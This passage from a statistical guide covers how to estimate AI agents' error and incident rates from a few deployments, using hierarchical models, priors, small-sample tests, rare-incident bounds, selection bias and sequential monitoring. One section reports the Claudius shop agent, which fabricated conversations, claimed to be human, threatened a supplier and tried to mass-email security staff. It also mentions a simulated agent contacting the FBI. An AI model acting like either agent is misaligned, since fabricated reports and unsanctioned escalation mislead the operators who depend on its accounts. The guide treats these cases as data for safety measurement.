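Partial pooling lies between estimating each deployment separately and assuming they all share one rate. A hierarchical model gives each deployment its own long-run rate, drawn from a common distribution that the analyst also estimates. Each deployment's estimate then moves part of the way towards the common mean, and it moves further if the deployment's record is short.

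### The two-level model and its shrinkage weight

Write x(j,t) for the score of agent j on day t. The lower level of the model describes the days within one deployment, and the upper level describes the deployments:

x(j,t) = θ(j) + u(j,t), where u(j,t) = φ u(j,t−1) + ε(j,t)

θ(j) ~ Normal(μ, ω²)

Here θ(j) is the agent's long-run rate, u is the daily fluctuation, which is dependent across days, μ is the average rate of all such agents, and ω² is the between-run variance. The analyst can replace the lower level of the model with two numbers per agent, the average y and the standard error s of that average, as long as s allows for the dependence between days.

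Suppose for now that μ and ω are known. A natural estimate of one agent's rate is a weighted average, wy + (1 − w)μ. Its error has two sources. The agent's daily fluctuations contribute a variance of w²s², and the agent's distance from the common mean contributes (1 − w)²ω². Their sum is smallest when ws² = (1 − w)ω², which gives the shrinkage weight

w = ω² / (ω² + s²).

In the invented example, daily fluctuation contributes 16/180, or 0.09, to the variance of 1.0 between 180-day averages. This leaves 0.91 for ω². For a 30-day history, s² is 16/30, or 0.53.

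| History | Standard error alone | Weight on the agent's own average | Typical error after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.73 | 63% | 0.58 |
| 180 days | 0.30 | 91% | 0.28 |

If a new agent averages 8.0 percent in its first 30 days and the common mean is 6.0 percent, its estimated long-run rate is 7.3 percent. An analyst who treated the days as independent would put 87 percent of the weight on the agent's own average and estimate 7.7 percent.

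Partial pooling reduces the typical error over many agents, but it can hide an agent that truly differs from the rest. If an agent's true rate is 10 percent and its first month shows the same rate, the model shrinks the estimate to 8.5 percent. An operator looking for dangerous outliers should also check the unpooled averages.

### A hierarchical model built for AI evaluations

The UK AI Security Institute has published software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes evaluation data as repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Its models share information across these levels, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. For pass-or-fail results, the models use a binomial distribution and express the log-odds of success as a sum of effects.

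The log-odds scale would suit audited decisions well because it keeps estimated rates from falling below zero. However, the basic binomial model treats attempts as independent after accounting for the listed effects. An agent's departures come in spells of several days, so the analyst would have to add a daily term with its own autocorrelation. She would also have to convert her logs, since the *HiBayES* package is designed for the output of Inspect, the institute's evaluation software.

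Luettgau and colleagues say their approach remains stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this with an agentic benchmark, on which the estimated effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much with the amount of data as it did under a bootstrap of whole clusters. This is useful evidence of stability, but prior assumptions can also keep an estimate stable. Having many data points also doesn't mean having many groups. Three agents with 180 daily scores each provide 540 data points but only three values from which to estimate ω.

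### What three to five deployments reveal about their variation

If the averages of k equally long deployments are normally distributed, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation between those averages follows from the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Deployments | Interval, as a multiple of the estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
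| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 |

The rates of the operator's three agents have a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so the true standard deviation across agents with this setup could be anywhere from about half a point to more than six points. At the lower end, nearly all such agents would have rates within a point or so of their average. At the upper end, these three agents would be unusually alike, and a fourth could easily average 12 percent. More days of data from the same three agents would not narrow this interval.

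The estimate can also be zero even when the true variation is large. The analyst estimates ω² by subtracting the variance due to daily fluctuations from the variance between the averages, and sets the estimate to zero if the result is negative. With three 30-day histories from the invented example, this would happen about three times in ten. The shrinkage weight would then be zero, and the model would give all three agents the same rate.

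In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) distinguishes the spread of a whole population from the spread among the groups in the data, which is easier to estimate. After 180 days, the operator knows each agent's rate to within about 0.6 points, so she has a fair idea of how much these three differ, but she knows very little about how much the next agent will differ from them.

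### How the prior can change the conclusion

A Bayesian analysis averages over all plausible values of ω instead of choosing one. It weights each value by how well it fits the data and by a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each value seemed beforehand. With many deployments, most reasonable priors give similar results, but with three or four, the result depends a good deal on the prior.

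Gelman tried several priors on the results of coaching programmes for a university admissions test in eight schools. A uniform prior, which favours no value of ω over another, worked well with all eight. With one or two groups, it fails completely, because the averaging never converges. With only the first three schools, it gave a usable distribution, but one with an extremely long tail of unrealistically high values. He therefore switched to a half-Cauchy prior, which is nearly flat up to a chosen scale A and then falls off gradually, in proportion to

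1 / (1 + (ω/A)²).

He set A to 25 test points, a little more than he expected ω to be. This removed most of the tail without visibly distorting the rest. He advises starting with the uniform prior, but considering one like the half-Cauchy when there are fewer than about five groups.

He advises against the inverse-gamma prior with both parameters set to 0.001, which was then a common default. It has a sharp peak near zero, and in the eight-school example it lowered the estimate of ω and pulled the schools' estimates together. For an operator, the same effect would come close to full pooling of the deployments. *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter* (Polson and Scott, 2012) also recommends the half-Cauchy as the default. In the simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021), the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, gave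 less biased estimates of the standard deviation in most settings, but inverse-gamma priors generally gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

The next table applies two of these priors to the invented example. The half-Cauchy has a scale of 2.0 points, twice the spread among the laboratory's runs. The rows with five deployments add two agents that averaged 5.0 and 7.0 percent, so the mean stays at 6.0 percent and the standard deviation at 1.0 point.

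| Deployments | Prior on ω | 95 percent interval for the average of all such deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Uniform | −4 to 16 |
| 3 | Half-Cauchy, scale 2.0 | 3.7 to 8.3 |
| 5 | Uniform | 4.4 to 7.6 |
| 5 | Half-Cauchy, scale 2.0 | 4.7 to 7.3 |

The first interval includes negative rates, which are impossible. With long histories, the uniform prior gives nearly the same interval as a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. When k = 3, there is only one degree of freedom, and the 95% cut-off is 12.7.

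With five deployments, the laboratory's 4.5 percent lies inside the uniform prior's interval but outside the half-Cauchy's. Both priors are reasonable, but the operator would find a mismatch only under the half-Cauchy. She should choose the prior before seeing the averages and also report the result under the other one. Gelman regards any such prior as provisional and would revise it if the result contradicts something the analyst already knows. The operator could reasonably revise a prior on those grounds if its interval includes negative error rates, but not merely because she dislikes the answer.

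### Tests that use one number per deployment

An operator can avoid choosing a prior by reducing each deployment to one average and applying a t test to the averages. Ibragimov and Müller (2010), in *t−statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference*, justify this with a theorem by Bakirov and Székely about independent, normally distributed values with the same mean but different variances. For such values, a two-sided t test at the 5 percent level raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the variances are, even if there are only two values. Deployments can therefore differ in length, in autocorrelation and in how many decisions the auditors checked. The analyst needs no model of the dependence between days, provided that each average is roughly normal and the deployments are independent.

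This is more favourable to the t test than the comparison in *HiBayES*, which says that t tests are strictly valid only with large amounts of data and that they assume equal variances across groups.

With three deployments, the gap of 1.5 points between the agents and the laboratory, divided by its standard error, is

1.5 / √(1.0²/3 + 1.0²/20) = 2.4.

*Inference with Few Heterogeneous Clusters* (Ibragimov and Müller, 2016) extends the authors' earlier method to comparisons of two sets of groups, like this one. A cautious version sets the degrees of freedom to the number of groups in the smaller set, minus one. With three deployments, that gives two degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 4.3, so the test does not detect a mismatch. With five, the statistic is 3.0 and the cut-off is 2.8, so the test detects one.

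The t test in the 2010 paper has less power than a test that uses the true variance, by up to 32 percentage points with four groups, 13 with eight and 6 with sixteen.

If the averages are far from normal, Ibragimov and Müller suggest sign or rank tests, but these need more deployments. Even if all five agents had rates above 4.5 percent, a signed-rank test could not give a two-sided p-value below 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. Six agents could give about 0.03.

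Medical researchers have a similar problem when they combine a few trials of one treatment. The traditional DerSimonian–Laird method estimates the variance between trials and then proceeds as if that estimate were exact. The Hartung–Knapp correction keeps the same combined estimate but changes its interval:

1. Weight each trial's result y by 1/(s² + ω²), using the estimated ω, and calculate the weighted average.
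2. Multiply each trial's squared distance from this average by its weight, add up the results and divide by k − 1. Call this q.
3. Calculate the standard error as √(q / sum of the weights).
4. Multiply it by the cut-off from a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, instead of by 1.96.

If all deployments have the same standard error, this gives exactly the ordinary t interval. Otherwise it gives longer histories more weight, but not in proportion to their length. In the invented example, a 180-day history gets only 1.4 times the weight of a 30-day one.

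IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis*, simulated 10,000 sets of trials for each of many scenarios in which the treatment had no average effect. Tests at the 5 percent level should have found an effect in 5 percent of the sets. The ranges below cover low to very high variation between trials.

| Trials | Sizes | False alarms, DerSimonian–Laird | False alarms, Hartung–Knapp |
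|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Equal | 5.9–17.5% | 4.7–5.6% |
| 3 | One ten times larger | 13.7–22.1% | 7.1–10.7% |
| 5 | Equal | 5.7–12.7% | 4.7–5.5% |
| 5 | One ten times larger | 11.6–14.5% | 5.3–9.9% |
| 20 | Equal | 5.6–6.6% | 4.6–5.3% |

The corrected test does worst when one trial is much larger than the rest, especially if the trials vary only moderately. This should be less of a problem for agents like those in the invented example, because differences between agents account for most of the variance even in a 30-day average. Of 315 medical meta-analyses that were significant under DerSimonian–Laird, 79 were no longer significant after the correction.

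The correction can make the interval too narrow when results happen to agree closely. If the three agents had averaged 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 percent, the corrected interval would extend only 0.25 points on either side of 6.0, less than the 0.34 points that daily fluctuations alone would produce. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, recommend a modified version that never lets q fall below 1, particularly when a few studies differ in precision. In this example, the modified interval would extend 0.74 points on either side.

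Three genetic studies of childhood arthritis illustrate the danger. The estimated variance between the studies was zero, but its 95 percent interval was so wide that between-study variance could have made up 90 percent of the total. The uncorrected and corrected intervals both showed an association between the gene and the disease, but the modified interval did not. With only two studies, the modified method is so conservative that it rarely detects anything, and the paper describes the choice as a trade between false alarms and power.

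Recent guidance still favours the Hartung-Knapp correction. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* recommends it as the primary method. Jackson, Law and colleagues (2017), in *The Hartung‐Knapp modification for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, accept it as a suitable replacement for the conventional method but would report the conventional results too.

### Borrowing the variance from the laboratory

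The twenty compressed runs give a much better estimate of variation than three deployments do, so an operator might use their standard deviation instead, as the prediction test already does for a single history. With three deployments, the statistic stays at 2.4, but using the standard deviation from the twenty runs lowers the cut-off from 4.3 to 2.1, so the operator finds a mismatch.

This conclusion assumes that the laboratory's runs vary as much as real deployments do. The runs may vary less because they share simulated customers. If the real standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 1.0, the test would show a difference about one time in six even when the averages were equal.

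The three deployments can't provide much reassurance. A test of whether deployments vary more than the laboratory runs would detect a difference only if the three deployments' observed standard deviation were at least about 1.9 times that of the runs. If the true ratio were 1.5, the test would miss the difference three times in four.

A simple way to allow for error in the borrowed variance is to find how large the error must be to change the conclusion. Here the mismatch stops being significant once the real standard deviation is more than 1.18 times the laboratory's. That is a small margin, so the operator should not rely on the result. If the mismatch stayed significant until the ratio reached 3, she could be fairly confident in it.

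A power prior, which Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen described in 2000, discounts borrowed data by counting each observation as a fraction of an observation. If each of the twenty runs counted as a fifth of a run, their 19 degrees of freedom would become about four. Adding the two from the deployments gives six, and a cut-off of 2.45, just above the statistic of 2.42. But discounting only makes the borrowed estimate less certain. It leaves the estimate centred on 1.0, when the likely error is that the laboratory's figure is too low.

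A better option is to put a prior on the ratio of the standard deviation across real deployments to the laboratory's. An operator might centre it on 1.5 and allow values from 0.75 to 3. When there are very few studies, Röver and colleagues suggest using outside evidence on how much they are likely to vary. For agents, the best such evidence would come from earlier setups that had both several deployments and a set of compressed runs. Until someone has collected that evidence, any discount is partly a guess.

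### Which deployments belong in one distribution

Every method in this section assumes that the deployments are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the scores, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate from one than from another. Three agents with the same setup, started in the same month for similar customers, might be exchangeable, but an agent on an older model would not be exchangeable with them. The methods also assume that the deployments are independent given their common average.

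Analysts usually handle a known difference between deployments by adding it to the hierarchical model, so that deployments vary around an average for their own AI model or customer type. Each addition leaves less information for estimating ω, and Gelman notes that three groups may then be too few for his uniform prior. With five agents on two AI models, only three degrees of freedom remain for estimating ω.

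The AI Village agents are hard to pool for this reason. They run on different models, a minority use different scaffolding, and some have individual goals as well as the shared one. They also share a chat, so they aren't independent. AI Digest's dataset has 31 rows in its table of agents and one row in its table of villages, so the sample size is one for a question about how another village would develop.

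Shared influences do more damage than known differences because they can't be detected from the scores. If the same event raises every agent's rate by a point, their average rises by a point but their spread stays the same. The next table shows how this affects a 5 percent t test with five deployments. The correlation is the proportion of the variance in the deployments' averages that comes from influences they all share.

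| Correlation between deployments | Independent deployments that five are worth | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 32% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 58% |

Adding deployments helps little, because at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand agents would give only as much information as two independent ones. Ibragimov and Müller's calculations are more reassuring, but they concern weaker dependence. With four groups of equal variance, and correlation that fades from one group to the next, the false alarm rate exceeded 7.5 percent only when the correlation between neighbouring groups was above 0.18.

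Whether a shared influence matters depends on the comparison. Deployments of one model share its faults, but these cancel out of the gap between real deployments and compressed runs if the compressed runs use the same model and bring out the faults equally. An influence that only the real deployments share, such as a change to a website all the agents use, remains in the gap. For conclusions about other models, any number of deployments of one model count as a single unit, because the next model may not have the same faults.

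The 2016 paper by Ibragimov and Müller includes a test of whether data are grouped at the right level. Only an analyst with several customers could use it to check whether agents that serve the same customer can count as separate units. With one village or one model, she has to judge this from what she knows about how the agents are connected.

### Comparisons within each deployment

Doctors sometimes run a trial on a single patient, who alternates between a drug and a placebo in random order. In 1997, Deborah Zucker and colleagues used a hierarchical model to combine such trials of amitriptyline for fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. In the model, each patient had their own drug effect, drawn from a common distribution. The combined data gave an average effect for such patients and a better estimate of each patient's own effect.

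Each patient is compared with himself, so lasting differences in how much pain patients report cancel out, and only differences in how they respond to the drug remain. An operator could use this design to test a prompt edit by switching it on and off in random weeks, chosen separately for each agent. An event that affects all the agents in one week would then affect some with the edit and some without it. The main difficulty is memory, because an agent may keep notes it wrote while the edit was on. Drug trials have the same problem when a dose is still active after the switch, and they often leave a gap before measuring again, but a gap won't help if the agent's notes stay in its memory.

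In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), nineteen people used an emotional-support companion for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions, an average of 57.5 each. The companion kept a separate memory for each person, so the study resembled nineteen parallel deployments of one agent.

The researchers did not treat the 1,093 sessions as independent. To test whether people felt better after a conversation, they averaged the change for each participant and applied a signed-rank test to the nineteen averages. For one correlation, they resampled whole participants. To study change over time, they used mixed-effects (hierarchical) models. Helpfulness ratings rose by 0.029 points a day on a seven-point scale, while the number of sessions per day showed no reliable trend.

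One of their comparisons resembles a set of single-patient trials, though without random assignment. Twelve participants corrected the companion in some sessions but not in others. Mood improved by 0.56 points on a nine-point scale in sessions without corrections and fell by 0.27 in sessions with them. Because each participant had both kinds of session, differences in how cheerful people generally are can't explain the result. Bad days still could, because they might both lower someone's mood and make the companion easier to misunderstand.

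A comparison with compressed runs can't alternate in this way, because an agent can't spend every other week in a simulation and still have an ordinary deployment history. The closest substitute is for the laboratory to build several runs for each real agent, using that agent's task mix and customers, and for the operator to analyse the gap between each agent and its runs. If much of the variation between agents comes from their customers, these gaps would vary less than the agents' rates, and three to five deployments would give a more precise answer. The analysis still assumes that the gaps are independent, so it would not detect an influence that affects all the real agents but none of the runs.

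## Rare incidents, and histories chosen or stopped because of them

The incidents that worry operators most may happen once in a deployment or never. If a history contains none, the block bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero for their rate, although six months without one can't show that an agent will never do serious harm. A better method accounts for how long the agent ran without an incident.

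### What a clean record rules out

Suppose the invented agent had no serious incident in its 180 days. Let λ be its long-run number of incidents per day, and assume for now that incidents occur independently at a constant rate. The count over T days then has a Poisson distribution with mean λT, and the probability of a clean record is

P(no incident in T days) = e^(−λT).

The 95 percent upper limit on the incident rate is the rate at which a record of length T would have only a 5 percent chance of containing no incidents. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, that rate is about 3/T, which is known as the rule of three. For 180 days it is 3/180, or one incident per 60 days. An agent with that rate would cause about six incidents a year, so 180 days without an incident is only weak evidence that incidents are rare. If auditors notice only half of all incidents, the limit doubles to one per 30 days.

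Suppose the compressed runs show one serious incident per 100 simulated days. A real agent with the same rate would average 1.8 incidents in 180 days and have a probability of e^(−1.8), or 0.17, of having none. The clean record is therefore little evidence that the real agent is safer than the simulated ones. To show that at the 5 percent level, an analyst would need about 300 clean days. To show at the same level that the real agent is less safe, the analyst would need at least five incidents in the 180 days, because four or more would occur 11 percent of the time at the simulated rate.

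These figures hold only if a simulated day is equivalent to a real one. If the real agent makes half as many decisions a day as the simulated agents, its 180 days correspond to 90 simulated days, and the chance of a clean record rises to 0.41. Counting incidents per thousand decisions avoids this problem, as long as the decisions are equally risky in both settings.

### When rates differ or incidents cluster

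Some deployments may be much more dangerous than others, because of their customers or their agents' habits. Suppose rates vary exponentially between deployments, so that most have a below-average rate and a few have a very high one. If the mean rate is m, averaging e^(−λT) over all deployments gives

P(no incident in T days) = 1/(1 + mT).

With m at one per 100 days, this falls to 0.05 only after 1,900 days, or more than five years. A long clean record is less surprising than before because it may come from one of the safer deployments. The middle row of the table uses a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential.

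| How rates vary between deployments | Chance of 180 clean days | Clean days needed from one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.17 | 300 |
| Standard deviation half the mean | 0.23 | 450 |
| Exponentially | 0.36 | 1,900 |

Several agents provide this evidence much faster than one. Even if incident rates vary exponentially between deployments, the chance that three independent deployments all stay clean for 180 days is 0.36³, or just under 0.05. So 540 clean days from three agents provide about as much evidence as 1,900 from one.

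The laboratory can check how much the incident rate varies between its runs by counting the clean ones. About three of the twenty runs should be clean if they all had the same rate, and about seven if the rates were exponentially distributed. The analyst can use the rank test instead of choosing a model. If seven of the twenty runs were clean, the p-value for a clean real history is 8/21, or 0.38. It would be below 0.05 only if all twenty runs had an incident.

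Incidents may also cluster within a deployment, as when an agent acts on the same false belief several times before anyone corrects it. If they always come in bursts of three, with an average of one burst per 300 days, the average is still one incident per 100 days. But the chance of 180 clean days rises to e^(−0.6), or 0.55, and ruling out that rate takes 900 clean days instead of 300. Because the rule of three applies to bursts here, a clean half-year rules out only rates above one burst per 60 days, or an average of one incident per 20 days.

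### The Claudius episode

An agent nicknamed Claudius ran Anthropic's office shop. The episode in which it claimed to be human began on the afternoon of March 31, 2025, when it invented a conversation about restocking. When an Andon Labs employee pointed out that the person it named did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family.

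The next morning, staff questioned its promise to deliver goods in person, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never took place, in which it learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After telling staff this, it went back to normal.

The half a dozen false claims here should count as one event when estimating a rate, because they belong to one episode. The episode shows that an agent with this model and setup can come to act as if it were human during ordinary work. Any safety argument that assumes this can't happen is therefore wrong, as is any simulation that could never produce it.

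A single incident gives only a rough estimate of the rate. For one incident in 180 days, the 95 percent interval runs from one per 32 days to one per 19 years. Even this wide interval assumes that nobody selected the history because of the incident. Anthropic says it would not conclude from its one example of an agent's identity crisis that such crises will be common.

The cause is also unknown. Anthropic acknowledges that its setup was somewhat deceptive, since Claudius was told it was using email when it was actually using Slack. But the same was true on days when nothing strange happened, so the deception can't have been enough on its own. The employee's correction, the contents of the agent's memory and the date may all have contributed. Claudius recovered after discovering that it was April Fool's Day, but the episode might have ended anyway.

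An operator could look for the cause by restarting copies of the agent from a saved memory, as in the test of a prompt edit. But if none of 20 unchanged copies repeated the episode, the chance of a repeat could still be as high as 14 percent.

Comparing a single event with compressed runs is risky because the analyst usually defines the event after seeing it. Suppose the twenty invented runs contain no such episode in 3,600 simulated days, while the real history contains one in 180. If the rates were equal, the chance that the only episode fell in the real history would be 180/3,780, or 0.048. This seems to be significant evidence of a mismatch, but the calculation is valid only if someone had specified that kind of incident beforehand, because every long history contains something odd that no simulation has produced in exactly the same form.

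A broader category might include agents that lose track of their situation and appeal to the authorities. The simulated vending agent that tried to contact the FBI would then also count, and the apparent mismatch might disappear.

### How selection distorts the record

People mostly hear about long deployments that were striking or successful. Suppose 100 agents each run for 180 days with a true rate of one incident per 1,000 days. They have about 18 incidents in total, spread across about 16 agents. If only those 16 histories are published, readers see 18 incidents in about 2,960 days, or one per 165 days, which is about six times the true rate.

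Retiring agents after an incident causes the opposite error. Suppose the true rate is one incident per 100 days and operators shut down each agent at its first incident. Of 100 agents, about 17 are still running on day 180. Together they have run for about 3,000 days without an incident, so an analyst who studied only these survivors would report an upper limit of about one incident per 1,000 days, a tenth of the true rate.

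Including the operators' records of the other 83 agents would correct this. Together, the 100 agents have about 83 incidents in 8,350 days, or one per 100 days. Stopping at an incident distorts this estimate only a little if the analyst includes every agent and divides total incidents by total days.

If incident rates vary between deployments, the survivors are safer than average. If the rates are exponentially distributed with a mean of one incident per 100 days, agents that have no incidents for 180 days have an average future rate of one per 280 days. This lower rate is useful for deciding whether to keep those agents running, but a new agent still has an expected rate of one per 100 days.

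Selection can also hide a difference in average error rate between laboratory runs and real deployments. Suppose the long-run error rates of all real deployments average 6.0 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point, while those of the invented laboratory's runs average 4.5 percent.

| Histories that readers see | Average rate | Standard deviation | Gap from the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
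| All | 6.0% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Those below 7.0 percent | 5.7% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| The better half | 5.2% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The best of every ten | 4.5% | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| The worst of every ten | 7.5% | 0.6 | 3.0 |

If each operator ran ten agents and wrote about the best one, the published histories would match laboratory results almost exactly. More such histories would make the false match more convincing. The published histories would also vary less than real deployments, so a hierarchical model fitted to them would underestimate the between-run variance.

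Selection can happen inside a single history too. Alzahrani identified 482 records of completed work in his agent's memory but did not systematically count abandoned or failed work. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. The rate would be 96 percent if there were 500 attempts and 24 percent if there were 2,000.

The order in which deployments start can also matter. Li and Cook (2025), in *Group sequential analysis of marked point processes*, plan a safety trial of a device for collecting blood plasma, in which frequent donors tend to enrol first because they visit the donation centre more often. The busiest customers may likewise be the first to deploy an agent. Early histories would then contain more decisions per day, and so more incidents per day, even if each decision were as safe as in later histories.

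The best protection is a public list that records each deployment when it starts, before anyone knows how it will turn out. The operator would state what counts as an incident and later report on every deployment, including those that were shut down. For existing histories, an analyst can at least ask how many similar agents the operator ran and what happened to the others.

### Testing every week

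The probability of at least one false alarm rises quickly when researchers repeatedly test a growing record. The table gives figures from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, for a 5 percent test repeated at equal intervals.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Testing weekly for 180 days means about 26 tests, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 27 percent, even if every test correctly allows for dependence between days. The chance rises slowly with more tests because each one reuses the earlier data, but it approaches 100 percent if the testing never ends.

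Statisticians had known about this problem for years. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* mentions work on it from 1969 and describes McPherson's finding that ten unadjusted tests raise the false-alarm rate to nearly 20 percent. Yet when Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials, he found that researchers in 33 of them had analysed the results while the trial was still running. He got answers about stopping rules for 38 of the trials, and 22 of those had no such rule.

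Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level for every test, about 1 percent if there are ten tests and 0.75 percent if there are twenty. In a lymphoma trial with five tests, the final difference between two drug combinations was significant at the ordinary 5 percent level but not at the required 1.58 percent. He called the result interesting but inconclusive.

Incident counts have the same problem. Suppose an operator tests after every incident whether her agent's incident rate is above one per 100 days. With the usual 5 percent cut-off for each test, she would report a raised rate if the first incident came by day 5, the second by day 35, the third by day 81, the fourth by day 136 or the fifth by day 180. If the true rate were one per 100 days, she would wrongly report a raised rate at one or more of these five tests about 14 percent of the time.

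Checking a clean record every day does no such harm, provided the count starts on day 1 and ends at the first incident. The record can't become significant before day 300, and at the laboratory's rate it stays clean that long only 5 percent of the time. But an operator who restarts the count after each incident has about a 37 percent chance of seeing 300 clean days in a row during a 1,000-day deployment.

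### Alpha spending

Pocock's method requires the number of tests to be fixed in advance. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets proposed in 1983, lets the operator choose the dates as she goes. She decides beforehand only how much of the total false-alarm probability, α, the tests may have used up by each stage. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two common schedules, where t is the fraction of the planned information collected so far:

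- Pocock type: α × log(1 + (e − 1)t)
- O'Brien–Fleming type: 2 × (1 − Φ(1.96/√t)) for α = 0.05, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

For the average of a stationary 180-day history, t is roughly the day number divided by 180.

| Day | Used up, Pocock type | Used up, O'Brien–Fleming type |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 90 | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| 135 | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 180 | 5% | 5% |

With these four tests, the Pocock type has a cut-off of about 2.4 standard errors at each test. The O'Brien–Fleming type starts at 3.9 and ends just above 2. An operator who wants an early warning of harm would choose the Pocock type, while a laboratory that mainly wants a final comparison would lose little power with the O'Brien–Fleming type.

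The test dates must not depend on the results. If the operator adds a test because last week looked bad, the guarantee no longer holds. Standard cut-offs also assume that the data arriving between tests are independent of the earlier data. Li and Cook show how to calculate valid cut-offs when the same donors return, but their method relies on variation across many independent donors, and a single agent is like a single donor.

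In the invented example, this matters less if the tests are far apart. The averages of neighbouring weeks have a correlation of about 0.17, and those of neighbouring months only about 0.03. The standard cut-offs are therefore a reasonable approximation for monthly tests, provided the standard errors are based on the long-run variance. That variance is hardest to estimate at the first test, when the record is shortest.

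### Confidence sequences and their cost

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals C(t) for which

P(C(t) contains the true value at every time t) ≥ 1 − α.

A 95 percent confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each day, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95 percent interval offers that chance only for a single day chosen in advance. With a confidence sequence, the operator can therefore stop because of a bad week, or continue because the result is nearly significant, without losing the guarantee. Howard and colleagues describe a version that stays less than twice as wide as the ordinary interval over a very large range of sample sizes.

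Their method doesn't require independent days. It estimates the average of each day's expected score given everything that happened before, which may differ from the long-run rate when days are dependent. The invented agent's expected score rises after a bad day, so this average rises during a bad spell and can differ from the long-run 6.0 percent.

*Anytime-valid inference for time series via self-normalization* tested a method from *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021), which replaces exact guarantees with approximate ones that hold for large samples. The version tested assumes independent data. When the data had an autocorrelation of 0.6, its nominal 95 percent intervals all contained the true mean in only 23.5 percent of simulations. The self-normalised sequences did so in 94 to 95 percent.

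Ge and Liu (2026), in *Time-Uniform Dependent Central Limit Theory*, instead extend the 2021 method by using the long-run variance L. Their interval after t days is

average ± √L × √[((tr² + 1)/(t²r²)) × log((tr² + 1)/α²)],

where r is a constant chosen in advance. It determines the period for which the interval is most efficient. The next table sets r for day 180 and uses the invented example's true L of 16.

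| Day | Ordinary 95 percent interval | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±1.4 points | ±2.5 points |
| 90 | ±0.8 | ±1.3 |
| 180 | ±0.6 | ±0.9 |
| 720 | ±0.3 | ±0.5 |

On day 180, the sequence gives a range of 5.1 to 6.9 percent, while one planned test would give 5.4 to 6.6 percent. The operator would need more than twice as many days to get the same precision from the sequence.

Having to estimate the long-run variance is a further drawback. Both methods are approximate and need a waiting period before the first interval. Ge and Liu found that about 50 observations were enough for two moderately dependent processes, but they waited for 500 when a process had an autocorrelation of 0.9. The main simulations of self-normalised sequences used waiting periods of at least 250 observations. With a wait that long, a 180-day history of daily scores would end before monitoring began.

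Neither method protects against drift. The self-normalised sequences assume a stationary process. Ge and Liu allow the size of fluctuations to change over time, but they exclude random walks and lasting trends or jumps in the level. They also warn that an analyst generally can't rely on existing tests of stationarity to justify continuous monitoring. An operator who suspects drift, or edits the prompt halfway through, can't treat the interval as a guarantee for the agent's current rate.

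For a history of about half a year, a few tests on dates fixed in advance are usually the better choice. Confidence sequences suit deployments that will run for years, or operators who know they will check the results every week and act on them.

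## How much history is needed to detect a mismatch

An operator who sets a test date in advance also needs to know what the test could detect by then. If the history is too short, the compressed runs will probably pass whether or not they resemble reality.

Power is the probability that a test detects a mismatch of a given size when one exists. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, proposed reporting the smallest true effect that a study has a good chance of detecting. For the invented agent, this minimum detectable difference is measured in percentage points. The figures below assume 80 percent power and a two-sided test at the 5 percent level unless otherwise stated.

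### The smallest mismatch that matters

The target should be based on the decision that depends on the compressed runs. Bloom (2006), in *The Core Analytics of Randomized Experiments for Social Research*, calls choosing it one of the most difficult steps in design. He suggests the smallest effect whose benefits exceed the programme's costs, or the smallest that would matter for policy. For compressed runs, the equivalent is the smallest mismatch that would make the operator stop relying on them. In the invented example, the operator's target is the earlier equivalence margin of 2.0 points.

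A different decision can require a different target, even with the same runs. Suppose she uses them to choose between two prompts with simulated rates of 4.5 and 5.0 percent. A mismatch of 2.0 points that affects both prompts equally wouldn't change her choice, but a mismatch of 0.6 points that affects only the better one would reverse it.

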